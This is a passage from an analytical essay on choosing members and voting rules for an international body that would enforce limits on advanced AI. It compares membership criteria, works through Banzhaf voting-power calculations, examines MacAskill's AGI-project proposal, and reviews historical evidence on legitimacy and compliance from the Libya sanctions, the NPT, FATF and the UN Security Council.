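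Founders could be more candid and list the members by name, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council, but then a newcomer could never qualify without an amendment. A criterion gives excluded states something to argue from, even if its drafters were insincere. The IAEA Board could replace South Africa with Egypt because the statute reserved the seat for the most advanced member in the area rather than for a named country. But the outgoing Board decides which member is most advanced, so a newcomer with a good case still needs the votes of existing members.

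## How seat and voting rules change who decides: a worked comparison

Founders might argue for months over criteria that would select the same members. One way to check is to fill five seats from the same eight candidates, using each criterion in turn. Suppose the candidates are the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Britain, Brazil and Kenya. Only the first six are on the Track 1 list of Velasco and colleagues.

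### Five seats filled four ways

Computing power can serve as a proxy for capability. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the EU's share below 5 per cent.

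The data on smaller holders are poor. ABP Live (2026), an Indian news outlet, gives India 1.6 per cent without citing a source. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites a 2025 Epoch ranking that puts Norway and Japan after the EU. Japan and India therefore probably take the last two seats, though Britain may be close behind.

Population can serve as a proxy for representation. A simple test of a candidate's safety record is whether it has a public AI safety institute in the international network of such bodies. Velasco and colleagues list nine countries and the EU's AI Office as members in early 2025, including five of the eight candidates.

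Consent is the hardest to measure, because no state has authorised any of these candidates to police it. A signature at least shows that a candidate accepts common commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, six of the eight signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Since there are only five seats, the table assigns them to the five most populous signatories.

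| Candidate | Share of AI computing power | Population, 2025 (millions) | In the safety institute network | Signed in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72%: seat | 347: seat | Yes: seat | No |
| China | About 10%: seat | 1,416: seat | No | Yes: seat |
| European Union | Under 5%: seat | 450: seat | Yes: seat | Yes: seat |
| India | 1.6%: seat | 1,464: seat | No | Yes: seat |
| Japan | Small: seat | 123 | Yes: seat | Yes: seat |
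| Britain | Small | 70 | Yes: seat | No |
| Brazil | Small | 213: seat | No | Yes: seat |
| Kenya | Small | 58 | Yes: seat | Yes |

Each criterion produces a different set of five members. The United States loses its seat under the consent test, and China loses its seat under the safety test. Only the EU gets a seat under every criterion, and it would not if its 27 members had to stand separately. Japan would then take the EU's seat in the population column, because Germany, the largest EU member, has about 84 million people.

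If founders gave the seats to the candidates that did best across all four tests, they would choose the EU, the United States, China, India and Japan, the same five they would choose by computing power alone. This match does little to support the capability criterion, since big places tend to have both more people and more chips. The group also leaves out Africa and Latin America, which supporters of a mixed body would probably want to include.

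How a criterion is measured matters almost as much as which criterion is chosen. China has had binding rules for generative AI services since 2023 and the EU has a law covering the makers of general-purpose models, while the United States has relied mainly on voluntary federal arrangements. Under a safety test based on national law, China would therefore qualify and the United States might not, the reverse of the result in the table.

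The consent column would also change a great deal if it were based on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a treaty, unlike the Paris statement. By early 2025 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan had signed the convention. China, India, Brazil and Kenya had neither signed it nor helped draft it. Of these eight, only the EU and Japan had signed both documents.

Capability is steadier at the top, but estimates of China's share still vary widely. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch also estimates that smuggled chips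 made up roughly a third of China's computing power by then, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as a lower bound. China remains second on any of these estimates, but the differences would matter much more if the tier turned these percentages into votes.

### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can differ from its share of the influence. If one member has 51 per cent of the votes and a simple majority decides, a member with 20 per cent never affects a result. The Banzhaf index measures influence. The British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf made it well known in the 1960s.

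To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal. In each winning combination, one looks for the members whose departure would turn the win into a loss. These are called swings. If member *i* has *sᵢ* swings, its share of the voting power is

*βᵢ* = *sᵢ* / (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*).

Suppose a body has four members, the United States, China, the EU and India, with votes in proportion to their populations. A proposal needs more than half of the 3,677 votes, so at least 1,839, to pass. Eight combinations of members have enough votes.

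| Winning combination | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| India, China | 2,880 | India, China |
| India, EU | 1,914 | India, EU |
| China, EU | 1,866 | China, EU |
| India, China, United States | 3,227 | India, China |
| India, EU, United States | 2,261 | India, EU |
| China, EU, United States | 2,213 | China, EU |
| India, China, EU | 3,330 | None |
| All four | 3,677 | None |

India, China and the EU have four swings each, so each has a third of the power, even though the EU has less than a third of India's votes. The United States has no swings. Its 347 votes never change the outcome, because India and the United States together have 1,811, just short of a majority.

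Real bodies have had members whose votes could not affect the outcome. In 1964 the board of supervisors in Nassau County, New York, gave its members 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a measure needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a measure, and none could pass without two of them. The other three members therefore had no power, including the town of North Hempstead, which held 21 of the 115 votes.

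If votes are instead based on computing power, the United States wins every vote alone. With the EU at 5 per cent, the top of MUFG's range, the United States has 72 of the four members' 88.6 percentage points, or 81 per cent. One compromise is to average each member's shares of computing power and population.

| Member | Computing power: votes | Power | Population: votes | Power | Average: votes | Power |
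|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | 100% | 9% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| China | 11% | 0% | 39% | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| EU | 6% | 0% | 12% | 33% | 9% | 17% |
| India | 2% | 0% | 40% | 33% | 21% | 17% |

Under the averaged weights, the United States can win with any one partner but not alone, and the other three can win without it only if they all agree. This gives the United States six swings and the others two each. China has nearly three times the EU's votes but no more power. The result would be the same if China's share of computing power were 18 per cent instead of 10.

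Other results depend on small differences. In the population-weighted body, China and the EU together have about 55 million more people than India and the United States. India's population grows by around 13 million a year and China's shrinks by around 3 million, so India and the United States should overtake them around 2029. Under the same rules, India's share of the power would then rise from a third to a half, and the United States' share from zero to a sixth.

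A higher threshold can make small differences matter even more. If the body with averaged weights needed two thirds of the votes, the United States could block any decision. With 5 per cent of the computing power, the EU would have a tenth of the voting power, the same as India. If the EU's share of computing power were 3.9 per cent or less, the United States and India could reach two thirds together, India's voting power would double to a fifth, and the EU would have no voting power. MUFG's "under 5 per cent" is consistent with either result.

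Penrose proposed that countries' power in an international body should grow with the square root of their populations, because a voter's chance of deciding a national election falls at roughly that rate as the population grows. Poland argued for square-root weights in the European Union in 2007. In the four-member body, though, they would change nothing, because China and the EU would still narrowly outvote India and the United States. With so few members, even carefully chosen weights can produce strange results, so founders would do better to check each member's power directly.

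The index treats every combination of members as equally likely. If the EU always voted with the United States, however, the two would have 54 per cent of the averaged votes, and China and India would have no power in practice. The index also leaves out what a member can do outside the meeting. An American government with no voting power would still have most of the chips, and would probably ignore the body or leave it. The index is therefore better for showing whether a rule gives a member any formal power than for predicting who will get their way.

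### MacAskill's nine founders

William MacAskill has proposed much more specific rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Governments would build AGI and then superintelligence together, using a voting system based partly on Intelsat's. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. A draft treaty in the appendix would require permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the upper threshold in the MIRI draft.

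Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they kept to that limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The members would thus have systems that they denied to everyone else. Members of the MIRI council would obey their own ban, so this plan is closer to an enforcer tier.

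MacAskill proposes nine founding members and gives two main reasons for choosing them:

- The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance.
- The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips, which gives them leverage over AI development.

Taiwan has at least as strong a claim on the second ground, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. He also leaves China out of the founders, because he presumes the United States would refuse. Taiwan and China could both join later as ordinary members. He therefore sets aside his stated criterion for political reasons in the case where it would matter most.

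The nine countries have about 770 million people, roughly 9 per cent of humanity, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. MacAskill concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He thinks it may still be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control of AGI, and that the alternative is one country making all the decisions. That is a reasonable defence if the alternative really is American control, but it does not show that the group would have a right to rule the countries it left out.

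### What the United States could decide alone

Votes in MacAskill's project would depend on ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would get about 1 per cent and Kenya less than 0.1 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

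Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The other founders would have seats on the board but no voting power on these questions. Their seats would still have some value, because board members hear the arguments, see the papers and can complain in public. MacAskill says that American control of most decisions makes the plan more feasible and allows faster action.

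The rule for major decisions is meant to restrain the United States, but he describes it in two ways. His main proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, while the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. The main proposal's list of major decisions mentions the goals developers give the AI, the release of model weights, and deployment. The treaty's list adds, among other things, enforcement and whether a country is in good standing. These additions matter most to the excluded states, because a government that relied on the shorter list could argue that enforcement was an ordinary matter, which the United States could decide by itself.

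If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than the two thirds needed. Almost any founder could therefore keep the vote below two thirds by refusing, unless countries outside the founding group made up the difference. MacAskill does not say how the eight would divide their 15 per cent. If they divided it equally, each would have nearly 2 points, so the founders would fall short without any one of them. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have only about 0.2 points, and the other founders could reach two thirds without it.

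Under the main proposal, at least six of the nine founders must also agree, so any four can block a major decision. Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which have about 90 million people between them, could stop a measure that the United States, China and India all wanted.

Companies could change the balance of votes even though their own shares carry none. If they bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of those votes would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. If the two-thirds rule applied to voting shares only, the United States would meet it alone. The same would be true before anyone bought the open shares, so the project could begin with the United States already past the threshold. Other countries could bring the American share below two-thirds by buying a little over 1 per cent of the total equity, if the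 countries in good standing could vote. If those countries could not vote, the others would need to buy more than 11 per cent.

The plan's wording therefore allows at least three quite different distributions of power over major decisions.

| Reading of the rules | What the United States needs | American voting power | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty; only voting shares count; companies hold the open 23% | Nobody else | 100% | 0% |
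| Main proposal; only voting shares count; companies hold the open 23% | Five other founders | 25% | 9% |
| Either version; all shares count; the eight divide their 15% equally; only founders vote | All eight other founders | 11% | 11% |

The middle row comes from counting swings. The United States meets the vote test alone, but needs at least five of the other eight founders to agree. There are 93 ways to pick five or more of them, and the United States has a swing in each. Each other founder has a swing only when exactly five of the eight agree and it is one of them, which happens in 35 ways. The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373, so the United States has 93/373 of the power.

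MacAskill says that many of his specifics are surely wrong and that he published them so that others could improve them. The drafters of a real treaty could easily fix the ambiguity by saying that the two-thirds rule covers all shares issued to countries, that the founders' test applies to every major decision, and that enforcement always counts as a major decision. But they could miss the problem if they looked only at the headline figure of 52 per cent.

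### The choices that arithmetic leaves open

Calculating voting power in advance would let a government refuse a seat that looks valuable but carries little influence. Founders would still have to decide how much power each member ought to have. If votes followed population, the United States would have little reason to join, and the tier would lack most of the world's computing power. If votes followed computing power, the United States would have a majority, and the other members would only be endorsing its decisions. Averaging the two shares is a compromise, but there is no principled reason to weight them equally, and giving computing power three quarters of the weight would restore the American majority.

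MacAskill's founders' test doesn't require exact voting weights, only that the United States can stop any major decision but can't make one alone. He thinks other countries could get such terms by forming a coalition before they negotiated, since some of them control machines and materials that American chipmakers need. He argues that their threats wouldn't need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. This may well be right about ordinary decisions. It is less convincing about major ones, where a president would have to accept a veto by four much smaller allies over the use of the most powerful technology in the world.

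The four-founder veto would protect outsiders from a wrongful attack, but it would carry the same risk of delay as the dual key in Bosnia. MacAskill's separate idea of giving every founder shutdown controls would reduce the risk of delay in stopping the project's own systems, but not in stopping an agent that someone else had built.

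## Whether excluded states comply more with enforcers they think legitimate

If a treaty gave Canada and New Zealand a veto and left Indonesia outside the tier, the enforcers would still need Indonesia to comply. People who would choose members by capability can argue that it would, because the members could cut off its chips, reward it with AI services and, as a last resort, use force. Its government might object but still comply, as governments do with many rules. Supporters of the other criteria predict that states will evade, resist or abandon a regime they think unjust, and that no small group can watch all of them.

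The dispute is about sociological legitimacy, the belief that enforcers have the right to rule. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, but never on a body like the enforcer tier.

### How belief could change behaviour

Governments might obey an enforcer because they feel obliged to. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and their views on legitimacy predicted their reported conduct better than fear of punishment did. But Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour. In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found little evidence that changing people's views of the police would make them break fewer laws.

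Legitimacy could also make enforcement cheaper. Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005) argues that strong states prefer to rule through institutions that others accept, because coercion costs more. After the Security Council authorised force against Iraq, other governments paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War. The Council did not approve the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and the United States paid most of the cost. The comparison is imperfect, since Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid more than half of the 1991 contributions and had obvious reasons to.

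People in excluded states would know things that the members did not. An engineer in Jakarta who knew of a hidden project might report it if they thought the ban was fair, but not if they thought it was a foreign racket.

States that trust the enforcers would also have less reason to arm against them. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons, despite widespread fears about such weapons, because they sympathise with its cause. A tier that enjoyed similar goodwill might hold agents without provoking other states to build their own.

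A simple calculation shows when these effects would matter. Suppose a government would gain *B* from building a forbidden agent. The enforcers would catch it with probability *p* and impose a loss of *S*, and its own sense of obligation would make cheating feel like a loss of *L*. It complies if

*p* × *S* + *L* > *B*.

If *B* is 10, *S* is 40 and the government feels no obligation to comply, the enforcers need more than a 25 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. If *L* is 4, they need only more than 15 per cent, and tip-offs would help them reach that. But if *B* is 100, even certain detection would not deter the government, whether or not it feels that obligation. Legitimacy should therefore matter most when the temptation to cheat is modest, and least when a government believes an agent would make it permanently safe.

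### The sanctions on Libya

Hurd's main evidence comes from the sanctions the Security Council imposed on Libya in 1992. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two men accused of blowing up an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The Council banned flights to and from Libya, limited its diplomatic missions and later froze some of its money, but never banned its oil exports.

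For several years most governments respected the sanctions, including some, such as Egypt and Iran, that might have been expected to side with Libya. Hurd gives three reasons: the sanctions were mild, their sponsors put pressure on other governments, and the Council had followed its proper procedure.

Libya argued that the United States and Britain were violating the principles they claimed to defend, but it did not deny the Council's authority. A 1971 convention on aviation security let a state try such suspects itself instead of extraditing them, and Libya said it had started to do so. It took the dispute to the International Court of Justice and offered to deliver the suspects to various international bodies. It also publicly thanked governments that broke the flight ban, while hiding its own smuggling.

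In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity declared that its members could ignore the flight ban on Libya from September. That month planes arrived in Tripoli from Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic. Canada's ambassador to the UN warned that the Council could not exercise "leadership" without a "followership". By then the United States and Britain had accepted a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Libya had advertised much the same arrangement in newspapers in 1994, and American officials had dismissed it. The Council suspended the sanctions in April 1999.

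Defenders of the capability criterion could say that the sanctions worked, since Libya gave up the suspects. Hurd points out that Libya also gained several years' delay, a written assurance that the investigation would not reach its leaders, and prestige in Africa. Other scholars argue that all sanctions weaken as public attention fades. Hurd agrees that the sanctions on Libya became harder to maintain, but thinks this was because Libya had given other governments a respectable reason to ignore them. The African governments publicised their flights, which suggests they thought they could justify them.

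Legitimacy was probably not the defectors' only motive. Hurd notes that most were undemocratic African states with their own reasons to prefer Libya. They gave up little by sending the flights, and the Gambia reportedly sent one to thank Libya for paying its overdue UN contributions. The case is good evidence that doubts about fairness can turn half-hearted helpers into open defectors when defecting requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't show much about whether a government would give up something it badly wanted.

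The International Criminal Court, which has no police force, has had a similar problem. In 2009 the African Union told its members not to help arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, after the Security Council had failed to act on its request to defer his case. He kept travelling, and in 2015 South Africa let him leave although it had a duty to arrest him. Leaders who might face the court also had a selfish reason to weaken it.

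In a later work, *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, Hurd attributes the Council's practical power to a combination of law, political legitimacy and the interests of powerful states. He also warns that powerful states can lose the benefit of an accepted institution if others see them breaking its rules. Members of an enforcer tier would be especially exposed to this danger, because they would hold the systems they punished others for building.

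### What raises confidence in an international body

If legitimacy helps enforcers, founders need to know what produces it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Each person rated their confidence in an international organisation from 0 to 10. Some first read a sentence in its favour, such as one stating that the UN held its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read nothing. The researchers did this for the UN's work on security, its work on climate and the International Monetary Fund.

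Each of the six qualities they tested raised confidence when they combined the three rounds.

| Quality described | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Fair sharing of benefits | 0.38 |
| Solving problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Equal say for members | 0.26 |

The experiment does not clearly support either the people who stress fair procedure or those who stress results. An equal say, which matters a great deal to supporters of representation, had the smallest effect. In security, the closest of the three subjects to an enforcer tier, only openness and good effects on domestic democracy made a statistically significant difference. Splitting the results by subject left fewer answers for each comparison, so the experiment could have missed modest effects from the other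 four features. The finding on openness is still awkward for a tier that would have to keep much of its work secret.

Dellmuth and colleagues also cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that international organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. A council of the United States and China would face the same problem.

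However, a half-point difference in confidence is weak evidence about compliance, because the participants were members of the public reacting to a single sentence, whereas governments decide whether inspectors may enter a data centre. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022), by the political scientists Thomas Sommerer, Hans Agné, Fariborz Zelli and Bart Bes, uses media reports from 1985 to 2020 to study public challenges to 32 international organisations. Crises weakened some organisations and strengthened others, partly depending on who was complaining, which casts doubt on any simple rule that unpopular institutions lose power.

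### Resentment under the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept its non-nuclear members in a lower tier for more than fifty years, and few have cheated, despite the charge of nuclear apartheid and decades of complaint about slow disarmament. The IAEA's board has reported six states to the Security Council for breaking their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Security fears and their rulers' ambitions explain most of these cases better than anger at the treaty's inequality does. Indonesia and Mexico have persistently criticized the nuclear powers but have kept to the treaty.

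"Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found that states that had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that states with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join. So an unequal treaty can restrain its members. This does not show that the members thought the treaty fair, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which had strong reasons to object, never joined.

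In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes much of states' acceptance of non-proliferation commitments to American power. She argues that states closely tied to the United States tended to accept new commitments readily, while others needed persuasion, rewards or pressure. This is probably the best evidence from the nuclear case for the capability criterion, and it also suggests that enforcers must keep rewarding states for cooperating.

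Resentment has had more effect on commitments that states may refuse. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, governments wrote the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. About 140 states have brought one into force, but Brazil and Egypt have not. Brazil said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. It also wanted to protect its centrifuge designs and its nuclear submarine project, so the complaint may have been partly an excuse. Egypt cites Israel's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

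In a 2012 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concluded that progress on disarmament could make some states more willing to support non-proliferation, but that other influences mattered too. That fits the record. States have mostly kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, for reasons of their own, but unfairness has made it harder to get further cooperation from them. An AI tier would need that further cooperation from the start, because inspectors would have to look for small, undeclared projects as well as large, declared ones.

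### A small club that changed other countries' laws

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is the best example for people who think power is enough to make excluded states comply. It has 39 members, and its standards are not legally binding. In a talk about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that the number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015.

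Most of those countries had no part in writing the standards. Since 2010 the task force has regularly published lists of countries that do too little to meet them. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the lists work through banks. Regulators fine banks that do not check risky customers, and the lists give banks an easy sign of risk. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and its own banks press the government to change the law. Morse calls the system "very unequal", but on her account it worked anyway.

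A tier could do something similar by publishing a list of countries with poor controls on AI. Cloud companies and chip sellers would avoid those countries to protect themselves, so the enforcers would rarely have to threaten anyone.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets punish listed countries. Morse's estimate that listing cut banks' cross-border liabilities by about 14 per cent relied on ten countries with complete data. A later replication, covering 47 listed countries and 88 that had never been listed, found a fall of only about 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Banks consult many lists and can buy detailed information about individual customers.

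If the replication is right, governments changed their laws largely because they expected a punishment that seldom came. This still supports the view that power drives compliance, since a tier might get states to comply through a reputation for toughness. But a reputation based on a false belief could collapse once a few governments ignored a listing and suffered no harm.

The lists have also needed some appearance of fairness. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that the task force suspended its first blacklist, begun in 2000, largely because the World Bank and the IMF criticised it. The current process uses published standards and gives countries time to improve. Zerden (2022), reviewing Morse's book, counts at least eighteen American allies that have been on the milder "grey list", which makes it harder to dismiss as a weapon against American enemies. He contrasts it with the European Commission's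 own 2019 list, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. EU governments unanimously rejected that list, saying that the Commission had not used a transparent process or respected the countries' right to be heard. The rejection may have owed more to Saudi and American pressure than to procedure.

Passing a law is also easier than carrying it out. In a 2022 review the task force judged that 76 per cent of countries had adequate laws and regulations, but that 97 per cent were at best moderately effective at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. That record might be tolerable for money laundering, which does its harm gradually, but it would not be for AI if a single uncontrolled agent could cause a disaster.

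### Whom people trust with AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI use effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). The median share across the countries who trusted their own country was 55 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

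The two states with the strongest claim under the capability criterion were therefore the least trusted of the four. The EU was trusted much more. People's trust in their own governments also varied widely, from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. Indians might resent foreign enforcers more than Greeks would, but the survey did not measure this, and it did not include China.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by University of Melbourne researchers working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation. About three quarters wanted international law to play a part, slightly more than wanted regulation by their own government.

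Both surveys asked about regulating AI, which most people would probably take to mean rules on privacy, jobs or fake videos. A person might trust the EU to regulate chatbots and still not want it to hold AI agents that others could not have. To be useful to founders, a survey would have to describe the arrangement, including the monopoly and the use of force, and ask people whether they would want their own government to obey.

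### Which jobs need outsiders

Outsiders' opinions matter only if the enforcers need their help, and some jobs need much more help than others.

| Job | What members could do alone | What they would need from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding new advanced chips | Nearly everything, if the main producers agreed | Little |
| Finding very large data centres | Much of it, from satellite images and electricity use | Little |
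| Following chips after sale | Some, through sellers' records or chips that report their location | Customs checks and honest resellers |
| Inspecting a data centre | Almost nothing without force or hacking | Permission, records and access to staff |
| Finding small or hidden projects | Some, through spying | Tip-offs from engineers and officials |
| Disabling a data centre | Most of it, through a cyberattack or airstrike | Sometimes bases or airspace, and restraint afterwards |

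A powerful state can sometimes get another state's help with enforcement by putting pressure on it. In July 2025, under American pressure to stop chip smuggling, Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Its officials could enforce the rule whether or not they thought the American controls were fair.

China reacted very differently to the same controls. After American legislators proposed that advanced chips should be able to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that same month to ask whether its H20 chips had tracking or shut-off features. Nvidia denied that they did, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by researchers at Chinese institutions, claims more broadly that export controls and "technological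 blockades" make countries less willing to take part in governing AI. Malaysia's behaviour suggests that this depends on the country. Unlike Malaysia, China had the means to develop substitutes.

Force helps least with inspection. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to the IAEA. Inspectors could examine it because Iran let them in. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which it accused of preparing the way for the attacks. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran may have wanted to hide the uranium anyway, but the attacks gave it a reason for refusing inspection that many other governments would accept.

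The tier's need for help would probably grow over time. As training comes to need fewer chips, dangerous projects could fit into smaller buildings that satellites would miss. Members could rely on their control of chips at first, but depend some years later on the goodwill of countries they had excluded.

### A better test

As a first test, researchers could use existing records to check whether states answer inspectors' questions faster, or accept optional inspections more often, during and after a term on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Elected seats rotate, and some regions share them out largely by turn, so the timing of a state's term often has little to do with its nuclear behaviour. If Board membership makes no difference, a share in decisions probably matters less than supporters of representation think. But membership also gives states information and contacts, so a positive result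 would not prove that legitimacy was the cause.

An experiment could separate these effects better. Several governments could set up a trial register of AI chips, and organisers could randomly assign half the data centres to a fairer procedure, with a hearing before each inspection, published reasons and a right of appeal. Auditors would later arrive unannounced and count the chips to check the reports. If fair treatment raised the share of accurate reports from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 385 data centres in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There are too few governments to run the same experiment on them. With roughly 95 states in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

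In Australia, researchers randomly assigned police to use a more respectful script at roadside alcohol checks, and drivers' opinions of the police improved. In a similar experiment in Scotland, drivers' trust in the officers fell.

Results from data centre managers may not apply to presidents, because hiding a few chips is much less tempting than building an agent that could change the balance of power. Researchers could offer some participants a larger reward for using unreported chips and see whether the benefit of fair treatment disappeared as the reward rose. Auditors would also have to check sites at random. Outsiders who trusted the enforcers might report more violations, which could make a fair system look worse than an unfair one simply because more of its violations were detected.

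## Whether the first members can later be joined, removed or replaced

Excluded states would have less reason to resist a badly chosen tier if they expected to be able to change its membership. How easily they could do so would depend on the founders, because whoever picks the first members usually also writes the rules for picking later ones. Nobody can pick the first members by an agreed procedure, since states agree on one only afterwards.

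Jean-Jacques Rousseau described this problem in *The Social Contract* (1762). A people needs good laws to develop the judgement to choose good laws, so somebody has to supply the first set. He wanted a lawgiver who would draft the constitution and hold no power under it, and he noted that Greek cities had often asked foreigners to do the job. States that had given up any claim to a seat could draft an AI treaty in this way. The governments that founded the United Nations instead drafted its Charter and took seats under it.

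### How five states got permanent seats

American, British and Soviet officials began planning the UN in August 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. Chinese officials took the Soviets' place for the last week. The proposals gave permanent seats on a Security Council to these four countries and, "in due course", to France. Roosevelt insisted on China and Churchill championed France, without applying any set test for membership. Roosevelt dropped his idea of adding Brazil after the British and Soviet governments objected. At Yalta in February 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed that each permanent member could veto any non-procedural decision.

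Fifty countries then met in San Francisco to finish the Charter, and many of the smaller ones attacked the veto. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, tried to stop it from applying to the peaceful settlement of disputes, but lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, ripped up a copy of the Charter as he told the smaller states that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter.

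The Dumbarton Oaks proposals had already offered the smaller states six elected seats on the Council, with two-year terms. At San Francisco they won two further concessions:

- a vote in the General Assembly's tenth year on whether to hold a conference to review the Charter, which no permanent member could veto
- an agreed understanding that a state could leave the UN if a permanent member blocked an amendment that most members had approved

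Neither concession has threatened the position of the five permanent members. In 1955 the General Assembly decided to hold the review conference "at an appropriate time", but it has still not done so. No state has left the UN over a blocked amendment.

A review conference could not have changed the UN Charter on its own. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the members, now 129 of 193, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 requires the same ratifications for anything a review conference proposes, so a permanent member such as Britain can block any amendment that would remove its veto.

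The usual defence of the veto is that the Soviet Union and the United States would not have joined the United Nations without it, and that the League of Nations had failed without the United States. This is a good reason for having offered them a veto in 1945, but a weaker one for letting each of them keep it for ever.

### What has changed since 1945

The UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110 by the end of 1963, mostly because African and Asian countries had become independent. That December the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Security Council, expanding it from 11 members to 15, and to raise the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Among the permanent members only China voted in favour, and France and the Soviet Union voted against. All five nevertheless ratified the amendment, which took effect in August 1965. Blocking it would have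 harmed their relations with nearly every newly independent country, and the amendment did not change their seats or vetoes.

The permanent members gave up little voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index. Before 1965, a winning combination needed all five of them and at least two of the six elected members. Afterwards, it needed all five and at least four of the ten elected members. Counting swings gives the following shares of voting power.

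| | Before 1965 | After 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Five permanent members together | 90% | 83% |
| All elected members together | 10% | 17% |
| Each elected member | 1.59% | 1.65% |

More states got to serve on the Council, but serving gave a state hardly more influence than before. The calculation slightly understates the elected members' influence because it treats a permanent member's abstention as a veto, which the Council does not.

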